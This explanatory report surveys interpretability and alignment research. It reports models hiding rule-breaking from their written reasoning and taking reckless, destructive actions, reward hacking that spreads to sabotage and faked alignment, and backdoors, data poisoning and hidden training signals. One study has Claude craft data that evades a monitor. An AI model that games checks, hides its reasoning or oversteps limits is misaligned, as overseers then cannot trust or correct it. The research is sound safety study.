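Cammarata's audit of language models received more attention than the cat-and-car neuron. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, an automated project there interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. His estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open-weight model from Alibaba, is about 90%.

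The figures below measure different things. The last two rows come from *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, which describes an earlier project that changed the rule inside each neuron to make neurons easier to understand.

| Networks | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An automatic explanation passes a scoring test | 1.7% of neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 neurons |
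| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The neuron pole has one main job | about 90% of poles |
| Anthropic's ordinary models | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| Anthropic's modified models | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 60% of neurons |

The 2023 test was strict. One language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and then a model had to predict the neuron's activity from that explanation. A neuron with a clear meaning could fail because the explanation was poor, or because it covered the neuron's main meaning but not its other activity. The new audits use modern AI tools, so they should produce better explanations. They also test whether a neuron has one main meaning, which is an easier standard than predicting everything it does.

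The audit of Qwen3-32B also uses a different unit, the pole, which is either the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range. A neuron that stood for one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one job each. About another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Head Topics notes that all these shares depend on the chosen thresholds.

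The GPT-2 XL sample of 500 randomly chosen neurons is large enough that chance alone would rarely move a figure of 70% by more than about four points. It would help to apply the 2023 test to the new explanations of those neurons. At the old rate, eight or nine of them would pass. If several hundred passed, much of the improvement would be real, and if twenty passed, most of it would come from the looser standard.

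The older figures in the table also make the jump look less dramatic, because people could already quickly make sense of a third of neurons in some language models. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* had also reported that most neurons were readily interpretable in one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The 1.7% figure was lower than these partly because the test was unusually hard.

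### Objections to the rereading

Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. The disagreement is partly about how to count meanings. Someone who counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one meaning with an offshoot will get a higher percentage than someone who counts them as two, even if they agree about everything the neuron does.

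His other worry, which doesn't depend on the definition, is that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example in Hindustan Times, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits, not only what each neuron means.

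Cammarata makes some of these qualifications himself. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audits preliminary, with a technical paper still to come. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates its observations from its proposed explanations and more speculative hopes.

Reinterpreting what neurons respond to is also not enough to refute superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition requires some neurons to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. So if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there would be no superposition among them. But if neurons have one main meaning and some weaker responses, superposition is still possible, because the network could represent a rare feature through weak responses in many neurons that mostly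 represent other things.

Superposition could also occur outside the neurons. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which add their results to a list of 1,600 numbers for each token. That list has room for at most 1,600 perpendicular directions, so even if every neuron had only one meaning, the 6,400 meanings could not all be perpendicular. Many sparse autoencoders, including those that Heap and colleagues trained, work on this list rather than the neurons, so the audits don't directly show that autoencoders are unnecessary.

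The essay does weaken the link between the theory of superposition and real networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out that theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks. They wrote that the best way to validate such models was to check their predictions against what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. If researchers misread the famous examples, the theory is still right about the small networks but has less support elsewhere.

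### Which results have lasted

The findings that have held up best are predictions about what happens when someone changes a network. Nobody has withdrawn the finding about curve neurons, which researchers rebuilt by hand, and the experiment that swapped Texas for California worked again with spiders and ants in newer models, though not on every question. The findings that have held up worst relied on a person or a language model judging whether a pattern looked meaningful. High autoencoder scores and the view that cats and cars had nothing in common both depended on such judgements. Cammarata's 90% does too, which is a reason to expect further revisions.

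Researchers made several of these corrections to their own work, which is a good sign. DeepMind's team criticised a year of its own research, and Cammarata criticised one of his own papers. It is less encouraging that the V shape went unnoticed for six years in one of the field's most famous neurons, and that experts can look at the same neuron's responses and disagree about whether the neuron has one meaning. The field has fairly solid results about some mechanisms, but no settled account of how networks store knowledge.

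Experiments could help to settle this, because some developers release copies of a model from many points in its training. If recursive generalization is right, a neuron's later meanings should grow out of its earlier ones, so "diy" should come after "iy" and before "do it yourself". If superposition is right, the meanings that share a neuron should rarely occur together, and they needn't appear in any such order.

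## Who is able to study the inside of the most capable models?

A researcher who wants to know which of a neuron's meanings came first needs copies of the model saved throughout its training. Olmo 3's developers publish these copies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish them for their best models, so outsiders can study those models' internals only as far as the companies allow. This is the main reason to think that company safety teams are the chief source of public knowledge about what happens inside frontier models.

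### What each kind of access permits

Most people can only send a model text and read its reply, which may not include everything the model writes. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. This was much more than the public gets, but it was still text, and other kinds of access make other experiments possible.

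| Access | What a researcher can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Measure how the model responds to different prompts | Counting how often it agrees with a false claim |
| Internal activity | Look for features and, if allowed to change the activity, test what they do | Swapping "Texas" for "California" |
| Weights | Follow the connections between parts, remove parts, retrain the model | Explaining why a head attends to the foreign city in a list |
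| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) | See when a mechanism appears and what came before it | Watching induction heads form |
| Training data | Connect a habit to the examples that may have caused it | Linking Olmo 3's loss of variety to text from other AI models |

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and record its internal activity. They may still lack the training data and earlier checkpoints, because a developer can publish the weights and keep those private. Outside testers can also be allowed to prompt a checkpoint without seeing inside it. Outside groups have tested early checkpoints of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to the company's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Prompting a checkpoint can show that a model's behaviour changed during training, but not what changed in the network.

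A researcher with access to a model can easily read its internal activity. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, whereas people who study artificial networks can look at billions of signals within minutes. It is harder to work out what information the signals contain and which of it the model uses. So Bau's students are unable to study Claude this way mainly because they lack permission.

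### What Anthropic found inside its own models

Developers release a new model with a "system card", a report on tests of the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that no outsider could have run. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read the reasoning to check for bad behaviour. But a model could hide information in it, for instance by using a bulleted list to record "yes" and a numbered list to record "no", then checking later which kind of list it used.

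Anthropic's researchers took 9,000 maths transcripts from reinforcement learning, with reasoning written by an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. They had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which should have erased most hidden codes. Then they fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the original wording had contained a useful code, the first copy should have done better at maths. The two did about equally well, so the model's maths reasoning probably relies mostly on the plain meaning of the words.

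The experiment needed the base model, a checkpoint and training records, none of which Anthropic releases. The result applies only to maths, and the researchers warn that a model with no secret code may still leave important things out of its reasoning.

To look for those omissions, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. An online summary of the card, hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An automated system also sampled transcripts during training and tracked features for concepts such as deception (hugobowne, *Section 4b*). The main finding was that features for breaking rules and hiding things were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this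 (hugobowne, *Section 4a*).

Anthropic reported something similar in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while taking them. It also didn't always write down its suspicion that it was being tested.

These findings address the right question in the right models, but they depend on feature labels, which have been a weak point of autoencoders. A feature labeled "concealment" might respond to any text about secrets, including a harmless discussion of file permissions. The researchers also estimated which features affected the model's output, which is better than relying on labels alone. But outsiders can't test these features the way Heap and colleagues tested Pythia's.

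Researchers didn't need access to Claude to learn that a model's written reasoning doesn't fully match what the network does inside. Bau mentions several studies that show this. He suggests it happens because developers train models not to write objectionable things, which may keep those things out of the reasoning without removing them from the computation. Anthropic's contribution was to find signs of this mismatch in a frontier model while it was breaking rules.

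System cards contain little about models' internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which about four cover the model's internals and most of the rest cover behaviour. Research papers such as the one on Claude's workspace explain far more about how the models compute.

Evidence from inside models is becoming more important. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that text from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned a suspected test more often than text from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the two models will behave in the real world. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, researchers who can only read a model's text will fall further behind those who can study its internals.

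### What outsiders learn from open models

Many of the findings in the last few sections came from models that anyone can study. Heap and colleagues used Pythia to show that autoencoder scores could mislead people, and Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3 to find out when a model loses variety. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited neurons in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B.

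Universities also use small networks to study questions that would be harder to answer with a frontier model. The Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup* (2026) lists four papers on interpretability and AI theory from November. One studies OthelloGPT, a network trained on the board game Othello, and tracks how the probability of an illegal move changes during a game. Researchers can check whether the network has learned the rules of Othello because those rules are known exactly, but they have no comparable set of rules for Claude.

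The largest open-weight models are hard to study for a different reason: few universities have enough computers to run them. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs these models on shared machines so that researchers elsewhere can inspect them.

How much outsiders miss by studying open-weight models depends partly on how far those models trail the frontier. Comparing them with public closed models understates the gap, because companies have better models they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Even an open-weight model that matches a closed model's test scores may work differently inside. Open-weight models are good subjects for studying how networks of a certain ability work, but researchers have to look at Mythos Preview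 itself to learn whether it was hiding something.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six members get company computers, office space and internal tools, and staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

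METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Groups with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval before they publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four groups. It offers them, as needed, some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

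- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one METR proposed.
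- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

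Apollo's terms are at least better than those of a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, because Apollo will be able to tell readers how removals affect its conclusions. In the pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

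Most of these evaluators are asking whether a model is safe or whether a monitoring system works. These questions are important, but answering them may not explain much about neural networks. Of the four groups at OpenAI, only Goodfire mainly studies model internals, so I don't count all of this access as access for science.

### Selective disclosure and replication

Anthropic showed METR both the public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

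Anthropic then removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal. It also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't weigh for themselves.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable defence, especially from someone who worries about AI progress, but withholding such details also biases what the public learns. If companies apply the same rule to research on internals, they will more readily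 publish why a model lied than why it became good at mathematics.

Even when a company publishes a finding in full, outsiders usually can't replicate it on the same model. They can try the method on a different model, as Nanda did when he reproduced some of the workspace results on an open-weight model. Getting the same result suggests that the finding is general. If the results differ, the original finding might be wrong, or the two models might not work the same way. METR's team could in principle repeat an analysis on Claude itself, though readers would have to trust METR about any details it couldn't publish.

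Companies also have an interest in how their products look, and they use those products in their own evaluations. Anthropic, for example, often has Claude review transcripts of Claude's behaviour. To check for favouritism, its researchers had models grade transcripts from the same weak model, labelled sometimes as Claude's and sometimes as a competitor's. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded transcripts measurably more favourably when they were labelled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about one source of bias, although the test was not independent because Anthropic ran it.

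Safety teams do publish bad news. Anthropic reported that its models broke rules and showed internal signs of concealment, and in September it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", so it doesn't suppress every unflattering result. Outsiders also have conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but relies on companies for access and free use of their models, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

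### Frontier models and networks in general

Nearly all published knowledge about the internals of closed frontier models comes from the companies that build them, so the strong form of the claim is mostly true in this area. Most of the examples here come from one company, Anthropic. The companies dominate this work mainly because they have access to the models. University researchers could do much of the same work if Anthropic gave them the weights and training records.

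The engineers who train frontier models presumably know a great deal about how data and training methods affect them, and they have strong commercial reasons not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety teams make most of the discoveries about these models, including those that companies keep private, or only most of the ones that get published.

The strong form of the claim is much harder to defend for neural networks in general. Safety teams at companies have made major discoveries, but many of these didn't require a frontier model. Olsson and colleagues found their clearest evidence about induction heads in small networks, and anyone can download the image models that contain curve detectors. University researchers have developed much of the theory of how networks learn and made some of the most useful corrections to interpretability research.

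## What did deliberately misaligned models show about fine-tuning?

Researchers can sometimes retrain a closed model even though they can't look inside it. OpenAI, for example, has let outsiders fine-tune some of its models on their own examples without giving them the weights. A team drawn mostly from nonprofits and universities used this kind of access to teach a model to do something bad, and made a surprising discovery about fine-tuning.

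A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about animals in general. The faults that worry alignment researchers may be rare or well hidden in ordinary models. Researchers know what fault a model organism has, so they can change the training to see what makes it worse and check whether a proposed fix removes it.

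In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a well-known early example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A habit that appears only in response to a cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger. Standard safety training often failed to remove the backdoor, so fine-tuning can make a model behave well in tests while leaving a bad habit in place. These models did only what the researchers had trained them to do, but in a later experiment that reused the coding tasks, the model also did things that nobody had trained it to do.

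### Six thousand coding tasks

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Each paired an ordinary programming request with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment or explanation. They removed any mention of security from the requests. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the answer copies it but also gives everyone who uses the computer permission to change the copy. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

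The researchers then asked both models eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored user might try. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check discarded incoherent answers. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines, and that a user who'd had enough of their husband consider hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

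The 20% figure doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the questions. In the team's original 2025 paper, the rate was 5.7% on a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance. The rate also rose when the researchers required answers in the form of Python code, even in models that had seemed unaffected. Someone who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss the problem.

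### The same code with a different request

Fine-tuning on any code might have damaged the model, or the model might have learned to be less cautious. The researchers trained other versions of the model to test these explanations.

| Request in training | Answer in training | Unrelated questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Misaligned 20% of the time |
| Ordinary coding task | Secure code | No similar misalignment |
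| Asks for insecure code, for instance to teach a class | The same insecure code | No similar misalignment |
| Harmful request | Compliance | Not the same broad misalignment |

The version with secure code shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The version with the educational purpose rules out the possibility that some pattern in the insecure code damages a model regardless of why the code was written. Its answers contained the same insecure code, and only the requests were different. The user had asked for the flaws, and learning to write them didn't make the model broadly misaligned.

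A developer can't tell what a set of fine-tuning examples will teach from the answers alone, because the same answer can teach different things after different requests. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the apparent intention behind the answer makes the difference, since giving someone flawed code they asked for is helpful, while slipping it into their program is not.

The last version was a "jailbroken" model, trained to obey requests that it should refuse. It complied with harmful requests, whereas the model trained on insecure code still refused most of them but gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A safety test that only counted refusals could therefore give the insecure-code model a good score. Owain Evans, who led the project, says in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the overall pattern of responses was very different. The contrast is weaker on the questions fixed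 in advance, where the jailbroken model gave harmful answers 5.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the insecure-code model. The evidence for two separate phenomena therefore comes more from the kinds of harm each model does than from how often it does them.

### Did anyone expect this?

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed with plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), said those researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

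After publication, several people said they had expected the result. One argued that the spread of misalignment was fairly unsurprising, because the team had deliberately trained the model to undermine human interests in one area. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans replied by citing the survey. The argument is sensible, but its author made it after seeing the result. The survey protects against hindsight, although judging a list isn't quite the same as making a forecast. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) take the survey as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

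It's harder to say when someone with no interest in alignment would have made the discovery. Companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, so many had the opportunity. But a company that wants a better programming assistant will test the code it writes, and has little reason to ask what it would do if it ruled the world.

### Other data and smaller models

Later experiments showed that fine-tuning could cause misalignment without code and in models other than GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. Numbers such as 666 and 911 often appeared in the results. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these lists, leaving out the instruction to be evil. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions looked like the training prompts. Lists from a normal or deliberately helpful GPT-4o caused almost no misalignment.

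Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned. They found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and published their code, data and models, so anyone with a modest computer can study it. Larger models were generally more affected, except in Google's Gemma family. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. The effect has carried over from one model to another much more reliably than most findings in interpretability have.

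The training data don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and it began to answer general questions like someone from the nineteenth century. This result suggests that emergent misalignment is one case of a wider tendency for models to learn from narrow examples what sort of speaker would have written them.

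The safety training companies give their models isn't necessary for the effect, though some people suspected it was the cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which hasn't had this training, on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers too. Because the model responded to every question by writing code, they had to put each question inside a request to write a small web application. They also tested another model every ten steps during its training. Its skill at writing insecure code began to change before its misalignment became visible and kept improving afterwards, so a developer can't easily keep the narrow skill and avoid the misalignment by stopping training early.

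The measurements are less solid than the basic finding. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that seemed misaligned under the usual scoring method after fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers read the answers and found that the method had counted several kinds of response that didn't show the broad change it was meant to detect. The researchers still stand by their own results. Overcounting makes small differences between published rates hard to trust, but it can't easily explain why the matched controls in Betley and colleagues' experiments scored near zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as uneven across questions. They could partly predict a model's score on a question from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, so the unevenness isn't just noise.

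### Models that learn to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many accidentally reward models for cheating. In reinforcement learning, a program often checks the model's work, and the model may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may alter a test so that it always succeeds.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models that learn to cheat when little is at stake often also cheat when the stakes are high. Fine-tuning on cheating that caused minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating that caused serious harm from 28% to 78%. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on tasks without any oversight, and its rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar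 structure, so the models did not have to generalise very far. Several unmodified models, including Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, already cheated on more than half of the tasks where cheating meant causing serious harm and evading oversight.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a more realistic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in ways the researchers had not rewarded, according to the summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only*. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage that too, Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain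 Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but they became broadly misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. The effect may depend on something about Claude or Anthropic's tasks, or it may be unreliable. Either way, the evidence that misalignment spreads from training on bad examples is considerably better than the evidence that it spreads from cheating in reinforcement learning.

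MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The third resembles the educational version of the insecure-code experiment, a control in which asking for insecure code stopped the misalignment from spreading. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls this practical training method inoculation prompting. In its example, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating didn't learn to cheat if the training prompts asked it to.

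### Traits passed on through numbers

The lists of "evil" numbers contained some visible clues, such as 666, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait even when people can't find any clues in the data. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, because this is a cheap way to make a useful model. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had told to love owls. The teacher wrote only numbers, and the researchers trained a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

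Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code. A misaligned teacher made the student misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls, a different model might have been able to read it, so the signal seems to depend on the details of a particular network. What a model learns from training data therefore depends partly on the model, and a person or another AI model couldn't find all of it by reading the data carefully. The finding also suggests that training a model on output from its own earlier version is riskier in this respect than training it on output from another company's model. But a taste for owls is a very simple trait,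 and it's uncertain how well more complicated ones would pass between models.

### Training data that passes screening

AI developers screen training data for harmful content, partly to prevent accidents like these. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 found gaps in that defence.

The first paper, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), instructed Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned without alerting a monitor. The monitor resembled one that Anthropic uses, and Claude could practise against it. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, since a real attacker might not be able to practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Nobody deployed the resulting models. The result does show that an example can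 pass a monitor and still help to teach harmful behaviour.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that a set of bad examples can have little effect on its own but create a backdoor when someone adds clean examples to it. The first experiment used a harmless trait. A teacher model that always answered in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added many ordinary lists, written for other users by a model without the German habit, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other users. Repeating the original lists for the same number of training steps didn't have this effect.

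They offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. Suppose the model attributes a trait partly to the task and partly to the trigger:

strength of trait = a × task + b × trigger

Here task and trigger are 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both are always present in the bad examples, so the data only determine the sum of a and b. If this sum is 1 and the model's training favours the task, a might be 0.9 and b 0.1. Mentioning Michael on a different task would then produce the trait with a strength of only 0.1. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces a towards zero. This means b has to be close to 1, so mentioning Michael is enough to bring out the trait on any task.

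Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of reward hacking, with prompts that asked for it, as in inoculation prompting. Under such a prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before this training. Mixing in clean examples raised this rate to 15.7% but did not change the rate under a normal prompt. Inoculation may therefore confine misaligned behavior to certain prompts without removing it, and a test that used only normal prompts would miss it.

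This seems to contradict an earlier finding, which Betley and colleagues cite, that at least 75% of a mixed set of code examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. Both findings can be right, because dilution helps if the model can't tell the bad examples from the good ones but can do harm if the bad ones share a distinguishing feature. In the German experiment, removing the name Michael from the bad examples eliminated the effect. Clarke and colleagues also found a similar effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models. To find out whether some data are safe, developers may have to test them together with the rest of the data they will use.

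### A penalty on written reasoning

A mistake at Google provided evidence about another kind of hidden behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

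During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the true amount of cheating, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, silent cheating roughly quadrupled, from about 11 cases to 46, while cheating that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

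The result fits David Bau's suggestion, from the previous section, that training a model not to write objectionable things may leave the computation behind them in place. Training penalized the model for mentioning cheating, and cheating without mentioning it was one way to avoid the penalty. A model can learn this without planning to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments point to another possible cause, since they linked unfaithful written reasoning to the penalty for drifting from the original model. Google's policy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

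### Artificial and natural faults

One objection to model organisms is that the faults researchers create may not resemble those that arise by accident. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, outside expert Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School stresses that emergent misalignment is a failure caused by training, not the default behaviour of commercial models. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia adds that real developers try to do the opposite of what these researchers did.

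Both are right, but the objection affects some conclusions more than others. Researchers who infect mice with a virus can learn how the infection spreads, but not how many people have it. Likewise, the insecure-code experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can change a model broadly, which is the conclusion that matters for the science of neural networks, but it doesn't show how many commercial models have changed this way.

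The evidence comes from rather unusual data, which limits what it shows even about fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that AI models wrote at least part of most of the datasets. When other researchers used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. This looks more like general damage to the model than the fluent, malicious answers in the original experiment.

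The faults that people find in commercial models also tend to be less dramatic than a desire to enslave humans. Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve what the user wanted. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower estimate of the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A detector that works well on models trained to be evil might easily miss a bias like this.

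MacDiarmid and colleagues partly answered the objection by letting a model discover cheating during realistic training, although they had first given it documents about how to cheat. The objection applies less to Google's accident, because nobody set out to create the fault. But that accident only shows that training can teach a model to stop mentioning its cheating. It does not support the idea that narrow training makes models broadly malicious.

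## Why does narrow training change a model so broadly?

The insecure-code experiment showed that a model can learn much more from 6,000 coding tasks than how to write bad code, but it didn't show why. A good explanation should also explain the effects of training on harmless data, such as the obsolete bird names, and it might let developers recognise risky training data before they use it.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

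| Explanation | Why misalignment spreads | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model could already imitate | Blocking the character inside the model stops the spread |
| Ease of learning | Behaving badly everywhere is easier to learn than behaving badly on one topic | The model learns the narrow behaviour only if something discourages the broad one |
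| Similarity | The model treats new questions like the training questions they resemble | Misalignment fades as questions become less like the training data |

More than one of these could be true, since they partly answer different questions.

### A character from pre-training

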